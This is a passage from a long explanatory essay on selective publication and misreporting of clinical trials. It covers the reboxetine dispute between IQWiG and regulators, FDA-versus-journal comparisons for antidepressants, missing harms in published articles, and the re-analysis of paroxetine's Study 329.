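| Stopped because of adverse events, against placebo | 0.95 | 2.21 | 57% lower |

The 115% figure is calculated correctly but easy to misread. IQWiG's *Law must prescribe obligation to publish all clinical trials* (2010) understates the institute's own finding when it describes the positive effects in all the trials as only about half as large as in the published ones. The odds ratio did roughly halve, but an odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so the benefit fell by much more than half. Reboxetine's advantage in remission dropped from 21 percentage points to less than 4.

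The paper's claim that the published data underestimated harm needs more qualification. It is true of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects, but for adverse events as a whole, the published odds ratio was higher than the ratio for all trials combined. The published trials had data on this outcome for only 310 patients, and the confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 13.79. Adding the unpublished trials lowered the estimate but made it precise enough to show a difference.

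The estimate from published trials also rests on a single study, trial 014. It was the only one of the 13 trials that Eyding and colleagues rated at high risk of bias overall, because they could not tell how its patients had been randomised and blinded. Flaws in the trial may therefore account for part of the 115%. This does not excuse the missing publications, because journal readers had no other results to compare with trial 014's.

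Journals had published partial results from three of the trials that Eyding and colleagues counted as unpublished. The articles on trials 047 and 052 covered only subgroups of patients, and the one on trial 050 covered sexual dysfunction and other side effects but not whether the patients' depression improved. A search for published articles would have found all three trials but no usable result on benefit.

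### Whether "ineffective" was the right word

IQWiG's final report concluded that there was no proof of benefit. The *BMJ* article went further and called reboxetine "an ineffective and potentially harmful antidepressant". The confidence interval for response, from 0.98 to 1.56, includes 1 (no effect), but most of it lies above 1, so it doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. At its upper end, about 57% of patients would respond to the drug, compared with 46% on placebo.

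Pfizer disagreed with the verdict but did not dispute any particular figure. In *IQWiG analysis slams Pfizer’s antidepressant reboxetine* (2010), a spokesperson told PharmaTimes that the drug was an effective option and that Pfizer disclosed its results to regulators around the world, who weighed the benefits and risks. Roche had defended Tamiflu in much the same way, by pointing to regulators. In this case, European regulators reexamined the evidence, and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published their findings in September 2011 in *Reboxetine* (2011).

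The regulators pooled 11 placebo-controlled trials and obtained a statistically significant odds ratio for response of 1.47 (1.10 to 1.97). Eyding and colleagues' figure of 1.24 came from only seven of these trials. The main dispute was over trial 091, in which 20 of 27 hospital patients responded to reboxetine and 5 of 25 to placebo, an odds ratio of 11.43.

Eyding and colleagues had left trial 091 out of the pooled figure for response and reported it separately. Their rule was not to pool trials when I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, exceeded 50%. Including trial 091 raised I² from 42% to 67%. In *Reboxetine* (2011), a notice in the MHRA's *Drug Safety Update*, the regulators objected that being a statistical outlier is not an adequate reason to omit a valid study. They also pointed out that the German team had kept trial 091 in its analysis of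 harms.

The objection is partly right, because leaving out trial 091 did affect the result. A standard random-effects calculation from the counts in the *BMJ* article, with the trial included, gives an odds ratio of about 1.38 and an interval from just above 1.00 to 1.89. Including this one trial, with 52 analysed patients, therefore makes the result statistically significant. But there are reasons to give the trial little weight. In the placebo group, 57% of patients dropped out, against 14% on reboxetine, and the analysis used each person's last recorded score. People who left early had less time to improve. If they left because the placebo was not helping, the comparison may still be fair, but 28 patients per group is too few to tell. The finding on remission is unaffected, because trial 091 contributed no data to it.

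The other three trials that the regulators added were also early, and mostly in hospital patients. Trials 008 and 009 lasted four weeks, and the German review required at least six. Eyding and colleagues nevertheless discussed the published results of what appears to be trial 008, in which 60% of patients on reboxetine and 35% on placebo responded. The fourth added trial, 032b, had 50 analysed patients, most of them elderly, and slightly favoured placebo. The list that Pfizer gave IQWiG includes a 032 and a 032a, but no trial numbered 032b.

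Pooling all 11 trials did not resolve the inconsistency between their results. I² is about 64% when calculated from the regulators' counts, so IQWiG's rule would have excluded their pooled estimate too. The regulators doubted that an overall analysis was the best way to interpret such inconsistent data. They also acknowledged that the two results were "actually fairly similar", with about 51% of patients responding to reboxetine and 44 to 46% to placebo.

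They then looked for patients in whom reboxetine might work better. Two large trials, 046 and 047, had enrolled people with different degrees of depression:

| Patients in trials 046 and 047 | Responded to reboxetine | Responded to placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Mild or moderate depression | 51 of 113 (45%) | 70 of 126 (56%) |
| Severe depression | 212 of 377 (56%) | 174 of 361 (48%) |

From this the regulators concluded that reboxetine is effective in severe depression. Their other figures make that conclusion doubtful. By their own account, almost all the remaining trials enrolled severely depressed people. Three of these, numbers 045, 049 and 050, took place entirely or mainly among outpatients. Across the three, 138 of 333 patients responded to reboxetine (41%) and 136 of 330 to placebo (41%). If reboxetine were effective in severe depression, these trials should have shown a benefit.

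The treatment setting fits the results better. In the three trials conducted only in hospitals (008, 009 and 091), 61% of patients responded to reboxetine and 33% to placebo. Eyding and colleagues had also identified the setting as the most likely reason why the trials disagreed. Hospital patients may be ill in a different way, or may keep taking a drug with unpleasant side effects because nurses supervise them. But the three hospital trials were small and took place between 1987 and 1990, so some other difference in early trials could equally explain their results. IQWiG could not investigate further because it had only summary figures for each trial. With individual participant data, it could have separated hospital patients from outpatients in the trials that enrolled both.

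The regulators considered restricting reboxetine to hospitals but decided against it, partly because of the burden on health services, and left the licence unchanged. They found nothing new on safety, which does not contradict IQWiG. The side effects that made people stop treatment were already on the label, and IQWiG argued that patients accepted them for little or no benefit.

American regulators had reached a more sceptical conclusion ten years earlier. The FDA gave reboxetine preliminary approval in 1999, based mostly on trials from outside the United States. After receiving the results of later American and Canadian trials, it refused final approval in 2001, citing "a lack of compelling evidence of efficacy", as Wieseler and colleagues recount. European regulators did not reopen their own decision, and no procedure required them to when another authority refused the same drug. The refusal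 also kept the evidence from the public. Eyding and colleagues found no reboxetine trials on the FDA's website, and a 2007 American law requiring companies to post trial results did not cover drugs that were never approved.

The largest later analysis supports a small benefit. In *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues (2018) combined 522 trials with 116,477 participants, and had considerable unpublished data on reboxetine. They used a network meta-analysis, which adds indirect comparisons to direct ones. For example, a trial of reboxetine against fluoxetine and a trial of fluoxetine against placebo together provide some information about how reboxetine compares with placebo.

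| Analysis of response against placebo | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Trial 014, the published estimate | 2.47 (1.49 to 4.11) |
| Eyding and colleagues, seven trials | 1.24 (0.98 to 1.56) |
| MHRA, 11 trials | 1.47 (1.10 to 1.97) |
| Cipriani and colleagues, network | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.63) |

If 46% of patients respond to placebo, an odds ratio of 1.37 means about 54% respond to reboxetine. This was the weakest result of the 21 drugs. In trials that compared antidepressants with each other, reboxetine was also among the least effective and had one of the highest dropout rates. Cipriani and colleagues accepted results from as early as four weeks when no later ones were available, so the short hospital trials could have been included. They found that older and smaller trials tended to show larger effects, particularly for reboxetine and three other drugs, so the true benefit could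 be smaller than their estimate.

"Ineffective" was therefore too strong. The data fit a weak antidepressant better than a useless one, and the three pooled estimates are much closer to each other than to the published one. IQWiG's other main finding, that reboxetine is worse than the common alternatives, has held up well, although an earlier meta-analysis by Papakostas and others had used the same unpublished SSRI trials and found no significant difference in response. Phil Cowen, an Oxford psychopharmacologist, told the Science Media Centre that the contrast showed how meta-analyses can disagree even when all the data are available. Eyding and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy, because the Papakostas article did not give the number of patients who responded in each trial.

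### Reimbursement and disclosure

The G-BA opened a consultation on reboxetine in January 2010. On 16 September it decided to exclude the drug from prescription under statutory insurance, as G-BA's *Zusammenfassende Dokumentation* (2010) records. The exclusion was still in place nine years later, according to KVBW's *Verordnungsforum 50* (2019), a bulletin from the association of insurance doctors in Baden-Württemberg. Reboxetine accounted for only 6.7 million of the 974 million daily doses of antidepressants that Germans used in 2008. At the prices above, those 6.7 million doses would have cost only about €13 million.

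The decision was reasonable even if reboxetine works a little, because insurers were paying more than three times as much for it as for drugs that helped more patients. Another option might still be useful for people who do not respond to SSRIs or cannot tolerate them, but the trials compared reboxetine and SSRIs as initial treatments and did not test this.

In its 2010 depression guideline, Britain's NICE relied on the published evidence and described reboxetine as superior to placebo and as effective as other antidepressants. Eyding and colleagues said this conclusion was no longer tenable.

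IQWiG used the case to campaign for a legal duty to publish trial results. AMNOG, a German bill on drug pricing that took effect in 2011, already proposed one for medicines. IQWiG welcomed the proposal but objected that it covered only selected trials and left out medical devices and other non-drug treatments. The bill would also have let companies keep older results confidential, including those from reboxetine's original licensing trials. Wieseler and colleagues asked for a further duty to give assessment bodies all the data they request, without restrictions on publication.

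### What gave the institute its leverage

IQWiG could not compel Pfizer to release its data. But it advised the committee that controlled reimbursement, and its approach was to find no proven benefit when a company withheld most of its data. After the June report, refusing to cooperate was likely to reduce Pfizer's sales. Pfizer had little to lose by releasing the trials, since at worst they would confirm the finding IQWiG had already announced.

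Cochrane's reviewers could not put the same pressure on Roche. When they dropped the Kaiser analysis in December 2009 because they lacked the data behind it, they were applying almost the same rule as IQWiG, and Roche promptly promised to release its reports. But no insurer or ministry had to act on a Cochrane review, and governments had already bought their stockpiles. IQWiG had most of the missing reboxetine data within about five months of its preliminary report, while the Tamiflu reviewers waited four years for complete reports. The Tamiflu case was harder, because Roche had to prepare reports on 74 trials of a far more valuable product.

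IQWiG was also lucky in some ways. It knew that trials were missing only because earlier reviews had mentioned them, and it usually had less success getting trial reports from companies. It put the reboxetine reports on its website, so other researchers could check its work without having to campaign for the reports themselves.

Its influence was largely limited to Germany. The exclusion did not affect reboxetine's licence there or anywhere else, and emc's *Edronax 4mg Tablets*, the British product information for the drug, was last updated in June 2025.

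## Comparing journal articles with regulatory files across many trials

Outsiders investigated Tamiflu and reboxetine because they already suspected that trial data were missing, so these cases cannot show how often journal articles give an incomplete or misleading account of a trial. To measure that, researchers take a group of trials for which they have both the public account and the regulatory file, and count the differences between the two. The result depends on how they chose the trials and what they count. Some have counted articles that contradict the regulator, and others have counted results that the public never saw. Fewer have checked whether the missing results would change the estimated effect of the drug.

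### Twelve antidepressants

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with journal articles. Robert Rosenthal, a member of the team, had coined the term "file drawer problem" for publication bias in 1979 (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*).

Companies must tell the FDA about their trials and methods in advance, so its files gave the team a complete list of the 74 relevant trials, with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the team noted whether the FDA thought the drug had beaten placebo on the primary outcome. They then looked for a matching article and, as a last resort, sent the company a certified letter to ask whether one existed.

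| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. In the 11 trials where the article's conclusion differed from the FDA's, the drug had not significantly beaten placebo on the primary outcome, but the article highlighted another, favourable result. Nine of these articles omitted the planned primary result.

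The classification required some judgement. Few articles named their primary outcome, so the team used the first result reported. The FDA had called six of the 11 disputed trials questionable rather than negative, a category that included trials with significant results only on secondary outcomes. The team also ignored articles that covered several trials, so some of the 23 "unpublished" trials may have appeared in pooled form. But even excluding the questionable trials, only 3 of the 24 negative trials had an article that presented them as negative.

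To compare the size of the benefit, the team calculated an effect size, g, for each trial. This is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. Because many documents did not give these averages, the team worked backwards from the P value and the number of patients, using the t statistic that corresponds to the P value:

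g = t × √(1/n(drug) + 1/n(placebo))

The pooled effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was 32% too high. If patients' results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that the average patient on the drug does better than 62% of patients on placebo, compared with 66% for an effect of 0.41. The published literature exaggerated a modest benefit, but the drugs as a group still beat placebo in the FDA's data.

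The same formula helps explain why about half of the trials failed. The median trial had about 150 patients. With 75 in each group, a trial needs a t of about 1.98 to reach the usual threshold of P = 0.05, so g must be at least 1.98 × √(1/75 + 1/75), or 0.32. If the true effect is 0.31, a trial of this size will reach the threshold slightly less than half the time. A negative trial was therefore weak evidence that a drug did not work, but omitting such trials made the drugs look better than they were.

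The team's figures also show how much of the exaggeration came from unpublished trials and how much from the articles. In the FDA's data, the effect size was 0.15 for the unpublished trials and 0.37 for the published ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the estimate from 0.31 to 0.37. The way the articles reported the remaining trials raised it further, to 0.41, so publishing an article on every trial would have removed only part of the bias.

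The published estimate exceeded the FDA's for every drug, by between 11% and 69%. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses these data, notes that all the fluoxetine trials had published results, but 67% of the bupropion trials did not. It also reports that funnel plots of the published trials were not lopsided for any of the 12 drugs. A funnel plot graphs trials' results against their size, and a lopsided pattern can mean that small, unfavourable trials are missing. Researchers who had only the journals therefore could not have relied on this common check.

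Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit manuscripts or journals had rejected them. Their sample was also limited to drugs that the FDA had approved, so it could not have included reboxetine, which the agency refused to approve.

### Whether reporting improved

Most of these trials had finished by 2005, when medical journals began to require that researchers register trials they wanted to publish. The American law on posting results followed in 2007. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013: desvenlafaxine, vilazodone, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine. The FDA had reviewed 30 trials of these drugs, with 13,747 patients, and judged half of the trials positive.

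Reporting had improved but was still biased. All 15 positive trials had articles that agreed with the FDA, compared with 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). The paper gives 11% for negative trials of the older drugs, although the 2008 counts of 3 out of 36 give 8%. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, an exaggeration of 0.05, or about a fifth of the FDA's figure, down from 0.10, or about a third.

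The improvement varied by drug. Every trial of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine had an article that agreed with the FDA. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, five of them negative, but journals had published only two, both positive, so a doctor looking up vilazodone was no better off than one looking up an older drug.

Registration may have helped. The paper lists no registry number for any of the six unpublished trials, while all 22 trials with a number were published in journals, although for two of these the published result was significant and the FDA's was not. But the unregistered trials may just have been older, and the newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished. The newer group includes only four drugs, so one company's decisions can change the result considerably.

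### Outcomes missing from the public record

A journal article can match the regulator's findings on the primary outcome and still omit deaths, side effects or quality of life. Wieseler and colleagues at IQWiG counted such gaps in the trials from 16 of the institute's drug assessments. They checked each document for 12 items, such as the method of randomisation, the primary outcome and adverse events. They found that clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, registry entries on 51% and journal articles on 46%. But they had articles for 192 trials and study reports for only 101, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the trials.

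Their next study, *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*, avoided this problem by using only the 101 trials with a full study report. The researchers looked for 1,080 outcomes that matter directly to patients. They counted an outcome as completely reported if the document gave enough detail to include it in a meta-analysis.

| Outcome | Complete in study reports | Complete in articles and registry entries combined |
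|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100% | 53% |
| Clinical events, such as strokes | 91% | 32% |
| Symptoms | 78% | 30% |
| Quality of life | 57% | 20% |
| Patients with serious adverse events | 88% | 51% |
| Patients who stopped because of adverse events | 91% | 72% |
| Adverse events of special interest | 84% | 27% |
| All 1,080 outcomes | 86% | 39% |

Fifteen of the trials had no article or registry entry. When the researchers excluded these, the study reports had complete information for 87% of outcomes and the public sources for 45%. Most of the gap therefore came from omissions in articles and registry entries rather than from trials that had neither.

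A strict definition of "complete" accounts for some of the missing 61%. For 14% of the outcomes, the public sources gave partial figures or stated only whether the difference was significant. The other 47% counted as unreported, but that category included results shown in a graph without exact numbers and statements that the groups had "comparable results". A reviewer could not use these in a meta-analysis, although a doctor might learn something from them.

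Study reports from 1989 to 1994 were complete on only 39% of outcomes, compared with more than 90% in each later period. The change coincides with the ICH E3 guideline of 1995. The early figure comes from 14 trials, but the change suggests that study reports are useful largely because regulators specify their contents.

A weakness of the sample is that companies chose which reports to give IQWiG and did not supply full ones for most of the trials it assessed. They might have held back the reports that differed most from the published articles, which would make the true gap larger. But the trials without reports were more likely to have a journal article (76% against 65%), so fewer of their outcomes may have been missing from the public record.

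IQWiG's researchers also had an interest in the result, because the institute depends on access to study reports and they declared that they support making them public. They wrote the definition of "complete", and one of them did the coding. A second checked a tenth of the entries from study reports and articles, and agreed with at least 97% of them. The coding therefore seems reliable, but a looser definition would have produced a smaller gap.

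### Missing harms

Golder and colleagues reviewed 11 studies that compared side effects in published and unpublished documents. They found that someone relying on the published versions would have missed an average of 62% of harms, according to *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines* (Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson, 2020). For serious harms, the figure ranged from 2% to 100%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular drug.

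A comparison of journal articles with study reports for orlistat, Roche's weight-loss drug, shows how hard it can be to judge whether the omissions matter. Hodkinson, Gamble and Smith (2016), in *Reporting of harms outcomes*, identified 31 trials but obtained study reports for only five. Roche had not sponsored 17 of the others, and the remaining nine were too old for its disclosure policy. Of the 326 different terms for serious adverse events in the five study reports and matching articles, 311 appeared only in the study reports. For three of the trials, the articles included none of the serious events in the reports.

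Hodkinson and colleagues describe the events found only in the study reports as mild and unrelated to the drug. "Mild" is hard to reconcile with their definition of a serious event as one that is fatal or life-threatening, involves an overdose, or puts or keeps the patient in hospital. In one trial, the events missing from the article included a death in the placebo group, and an ovarian cancer and two kidney removals in the orlistat group. Orlistat plausibly did not cause these, but an investigator's opinion about a single patient is weak evidence either way. Comparing how often each event occurred in the two groups is more informative. Of the 311 terms for unpublished events, 16 were more common on orlistat, 14 were more common on placebo, and 281 showed no difference. Two of the increases on orlistat, in narrowed neck arteries and varicose veins, were statistically significant. The team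 could not confirm them by pooling relative risks, because several trials had no such events in the placebo group. With 311 terms compared, chance could easily produce two such results. The unpublished events therefore did not establish a new danger, though five trials could easily miss a rare one.

The articles sometimes made orlistat look less safe than the study reports did. When the team pooled the results for common side effects, six estimates differed clearly between the two kinds of document. The articles gave a higher risk for four of these, including faecal incontinence and oily spotting, and a lower risk for two.

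The best sample of study reports comes from the EMA, which in 2015 began a policy of publishing reports without waiting for a request. Paludan-Müller, Créquit and Boutron (2021) used these reports to study 42 randomised trials of 13 modern cancer drugs in *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports*. The companies had much less control over which trials the team could examine than they had in IQWiG's sample, because the agency published the files under a general rule.

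| Information available | Study reports (37 trials) | ClinicalTrials.gov (36 trials) | Journal articles (32 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 37 | 36 | 16 |
| Patients with any adverse event | 37 | 0 | 13 |
| Deaths due to adverse events | 34 | 0 | 12 |
| How staff decided that an adverse event caused a death | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Patients who stopped because of adverse events | 32 | 28 | 25 |

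These omissions matter because cancer drugs are often toxic, and a person deciding whether to accept a few more months of treatment would want to know how many people the drug killed. Only 12 of the 32 articles gave that number. Even among the study reports, most did not explain how staff had distinguished deaths caused by the drug from deaths caused by the cancer. For serious adverse events, however, the free registry was as good as the study reports, so a reviewer could have filled that gap in the articles without special access.

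The documents often contradicted one another. The number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects differed between the study report and the article in 18 of the 20 trials that reported it in both. Paludan-Müller and colleagues counted any mismatch, however small, and did not say which document showed more harm. A mismatch is not necessarily an attempt to hide something. They suggest that different rules about which events to include could explain some of the mismatches. The documents may also contain data from different dates, since patients in cancer trials often continue treatment after the first analysis.

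Study reports also came out later than journal articles, at a median of 4.3 years after a trial's primary completion date compared with 2.2 years for the articles. The EMA stopped publishing new reports in December 2018 because of its move to Amsterdam and had not resumed when the study appeared.

### Whether the missing data change the estimate

Incomplete reporting does not necessarily lead to a wrong conclusion. If the omissions are unrelated to the results, they make the estimate less precise but do not push it systematically up or down. Bias arises when the results influence what gets published, as with the antidepressants. Most of the comparisons of study reports measured only how much was missing. IQWiG's researchers say that, except for reboxetine, they did not analyse how often the additional data changed the interpretation of a trial. Hart and colleagues, discussed later, examined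 how adding unpublished data changes the results of meta-analyses.

Jørgensen and colleagues compared study reports, registry entries and articles for 24 studies of the HPV vaccines, which protect against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The studies had 95,670 participants. A typical study report had 1,351 pages, compared with 11 for a typical article. The articles contained 44% of the data on benefits and 31% of the data on harms that the team found in the study reports. But the same meta-analyses gave very similar results for each set of documents.

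| Outcome | Risk ratio from study reports (95% confidence interval) | Risk ratio from articles (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate precancerous changes or worse | 0.78 (0.66 to 0.91) | 0.77 (0.65 to 0.92) |
| Treatment procedures related to HPV | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.80) | 0.75 (0.62 to 0.91) |
| Participants with serious harms | 1.01 (0.94 to 1.08) | 1.01 (0.93 to 1.09) |
| Fatigue | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 1.15 (1.04 to 1.26) |
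| Muscle pain | 1.41 (1.24 to 1.60) | 1.57 (1.23 to 2.01) |

None of the differences between documents that the team could test was statistically significant. This result is more convincing because neither Jefferson, who had led the Tamiflu review, nor Gøtzsche, who had fought the EMA for access to study reports, had an obvious reason to want the articles to come out well.

The team could make only 10 of the 21 comparisons they had planned for benefits and 31 of the 39 for harms, because some outcomes were missing from the registry entries or articles. Their study reports were also incomplete, and they estimated that as many as 40,000 pages from Merck remained undisclosed. Most of the trials compared the vaccine with its adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response) or with a hepatitis vaccine. If both injections cause the same side effect, neither a study report nor an article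 can reveal it.

Journal articles and study reports can also lead readers to different conclusions even when their results do not differ significantly. The team asked a doctor, who did not know the results, to pick out adverse events associated with postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a disorder in which the heart races when a person stands up. The study reports contained 56 such events after the HPV vaccine and 26 in the comparison groups, a risk ratio of 1.92 (1.21 to 3.07). The articles contained 6 and 2, a ratio of 1.79 (0.45 to 7.22). The two estimates are similar, but only the study reports contained enough events to make the increase statistically significant.

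This is weak evidence that the vaccine causes the syndrome. The events were symptoms rather than diagnoses, and the team added the analysis after planning the review. It was also one of 166 meta-analyses, so chance alone could explain the result. The public registry entries showed almost the same imbalance, 52 events against 23.

Trials of the painkiller diclofenac potassium looked better in the full study reports than in the journal articles. Moore and Derry (2018), in *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea*, examined study reports from eight trials with 1,909 patients, conducted between 1988 and 1990. They rated each trial for randomisation, blinding and its account of dropouts. All eight study reports scored the full 5 points, while the published versions scored between 3 and 5. The trial investigators had assigned patients by computer and concealed the assignments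 properly, but the articles left out some of these details. The full reports on Tamiflu had mostly lowered the reviewers' confidence, so a journal article that gives few details of its methods may describe either a good trial or a bad one.

The estimated benefit barely changed. For pain after surgery, the number needed to treat with a 50 mg dose was 2.2 in the study reports and 2.1 in a Cochrane review of published trials. The estimates were this close even though much of the data was hard to find. Data from 31% of the patients had never been published, and data from another 44% were in a defunct journal that PubMed, the most widely used medical search engine, does not cover. The Cochrane reviewers found those articles only because someone had searched old journals by hand. The two estimates also share some trials, so some agreement is expected.

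Novartis, which sells the drug, supplied the study reports, and Moore had advised the company on a related project. One of the trials had ended early because a centre falsified data, and the trial's report excluded that centre. Moore and Derry had no patient-level data to check the rest. The size of the effect is still an independent reason to believe the result. In the study reports, 59% of patients on 50 mg of diclofenac got at least half of the maximum possible pain relief, compared with 13% on placebo. A trial with 45 people in each group would detect a difference that large more than 99% of the time, so the company would have had few failed trials to leave unpublished. An antidepressant trial of typical size had only about an even chance of success, so companies had many more negative results to leave out.

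## Single trials re-analysed from their original records

Outsiders who compared journal articles with regulatory files seldom looked beyond the study report, which is the company's own summary of its data. Others have examined a single trial's protocol, patient-level data and case report forms for switched outcomes, excluded patients and miscoded adverse events.

The best-known re-analyses of single trials concern paroxetine in depressed adolescents, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, and the heart drug ticagrelor. As with Tamiflu and reboxetine, critics chose these trials because they already distrusted the published results.

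### Study 329 and the 2001 article

In 1994 SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began Study 329, a trial of its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil or Seroxat). The trial randomly assigned 275 adolescents aged 12 to 18 with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine or a placebo. The two primary outcomes in the protocol were the change in the Hamilton depression score and the proportion of patients who responded, meaning that their score fell by at least half or to 8 or below.

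Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and his co-authors published the results in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, concluding that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". Neither primary outcome was statistically significant, and a table in the article gave the P values. The favourable conclusion depended on four other measures of depression that were not in the protocol.

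*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on industry ghostwriting, reports that a writer at a medical communications company wrote every draft of the trial paper from a summary of the study report, with limited input from the named authors. SmithKline Beecham then distributed the paper to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents off-label (for a use regulators had not approved).

### How the records came out

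Many of these details became public through lawsuits. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data to make paroxetine look safe and effective in depressed children, as Zarin and Tse recount. Lawyers in a class action over Study 329 obtained company documents and paid Jon Jureidini, a clinical professor in Adelaide, to analyse them. In 2012 GSK settled for $3 billion with prosecutors, whose accusations included illegally marketing paroxetine for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

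The re-analysis grew out of a campaign to correct such articles. In 2013 an international group that included Doshi and Jefferson, from the Tamiflu review, started "restoring invisible and abandoned trials" (RIAT). They asked companies and investigators to publish their abandoned trials and correct their misreported ones. If nobody agreed to do this for a trial, outsiders would publish it using the regulatory documents. The group wrote to GSK on 14 June 2013. The company offered no correction of Study 329 and later replied that it did "not agree that the article is false, fraudulent or misleading".

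Jureidini and six others then set out to re-analyse the trial. They sent GSK their analysis plan in October 2013, and the company approved it in December. The *BMJ* published their re-analysis, *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), in September 2015, just over two years after the initiative's letter and 14 years after the original article.

GSK had already put the study report and most of its appendices on its website. These were enough to check whether paroxetine worked, but not whether it was safe, because some adverse events described in the patient narratives were missing from the report's listings. After long negotiations, GSK made available the case report forms for all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages.

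The team could read the forms only through a remote desktop, one page at a time. They could not print, sort or annotate them, and in practice only one person could do the work. She needed about 1,000 hours for a third of the forms, so the full set would have taken about a year and a half of full-time work. The team therefore limited itself to 93 patients: 85 who had left the trial early and eight others who, according to the study report, had become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from these patients' forms, with no apparent pattern. A company has good reason to guard adolescents' psychiatric records, but this system also prevented the team from reducing the risk of bias by having several people code the same forms independently.

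### The same efficacy figures, read against the protocol

| Result after eight weeks | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | P value across all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in Hamilton score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.20 |
| Patients who responded | 60 of 90 (67%) | 55 of 94 (59%) | 48 of 87 (55%) | 0.27 |

These efficacy results match those in GSK's study report. Le Noury and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they followed the protocol, which required a test across all three groups first and allowed comparisons of one drug with placebo only if that test was significant. In its report, GSK skipped that test and compared each of the two drugs with placebo on 28 outcomes, using two ways of handling missing data, which made 112 comparisons. Even if neither drug worked, about three of these would be expected to favour a drug by chance at the usual significance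 level.

Under the protocol, a difference of 4 points on the Hamilton scale was large enough to matter to patients. Scores improved by 1.6 points more on paroxetine than on placebo. The standard errors in the re-analysis imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 3.9, so the trial gives fairly good evidence against a 4-point benefit. The response rate was 11 or 12 percentage points higher on paroxetine, but the interval runs from roughly −3 to 26, so the trial is less informative about response. Le Noury and colleagues call the drug ineffective. As with reboxetine, that is too strong, because the trial failed to support the claim that paroxetine works in adolescents but did not disprove it.

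The main disagreement is over the four added outcomes. According to the study report, they belonged to an analysis plan that the company developed about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it. The original investigators, Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, wrote in a January 2016 letter to the *BMJ* (*Re: Restoring Study 329*) that the academic authors, not the company, had chosen the extra measures before unblinding, because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young patients.

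That is a plausible reason, and results that nobody had seen could not have influenced the choice. But the letter cites no dated plan, and the company had formally amended the protocol in 1994 and 1996 without adding these outcomes. Even if the investigators' account is right, two failed primary outcomes and some favourable secondary ones are a mixed result, yet the abstract described the drug as effective.

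### Recounting the suicidal events

SmithKline Beecham had coded adverse events with its own dictionary, in which suicidal thoughts and acts mostly came under "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues recoded the investigators' original descriptions with MedDRA, the dictionary that the FDA and GSK now use. MedDRA has separate terms for suicidal ideation and attempted suicide.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) | Risk ratio, paroxetine against placebo (95% confidence interval) |
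|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4.7 (0.6 to 39) |
| GSK's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 | 6.5 (0.8 to 52) |
| Re-analysis | 11 | 4 | 2 | 5.1 (1.2 to 23) |

The patient counts come from the re-analysis. The risk ratios are simple calculations from those counts, because Le Noury and colleagues chose not to run statistical tests on harms. Recounting hardly changed the ratio, but it narrowed the confidence interval enough to exclude 1.

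The increase came from recoding and also from counting events that occurred while patients were tapering off the drug or shortly afterwards. Le Noury and colleagues name three cases that others might classify differently. If two of the 11 paroxetine cases were excluded, the interval would include 1 again.

The article had made psychiatric harm hard to see in other ways. It grouped psychiatric events with headache and dizziness, which are common on any treatment, in a "nervous system" category that contained 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Without headache and dizziness, the numbers are 61 and 15, so the ratio rises from less than 2 to about 4. The article also listed only adverse events that affected at least 5% of patients. A problem such as agitation could fall below that limit if coders filed it under "anxiety" for one patient and "nervousness" for another.

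The team found still more adverse events when it read the case report forms of 31 paroxetine patients. The forms recorded 159 events, while the study report listed 136 for the same patients. More than half of the 23 missing events were psychiatric. The team also used the forms to reclassify why patients had left the trial. GSK's report attributed none of the early withdrawals on paroxetine to suicidality and six to "intercurrent illness". The re-analysis attributed five to suicidality, including one patient whom GSK had counted in a later phase of the trial.

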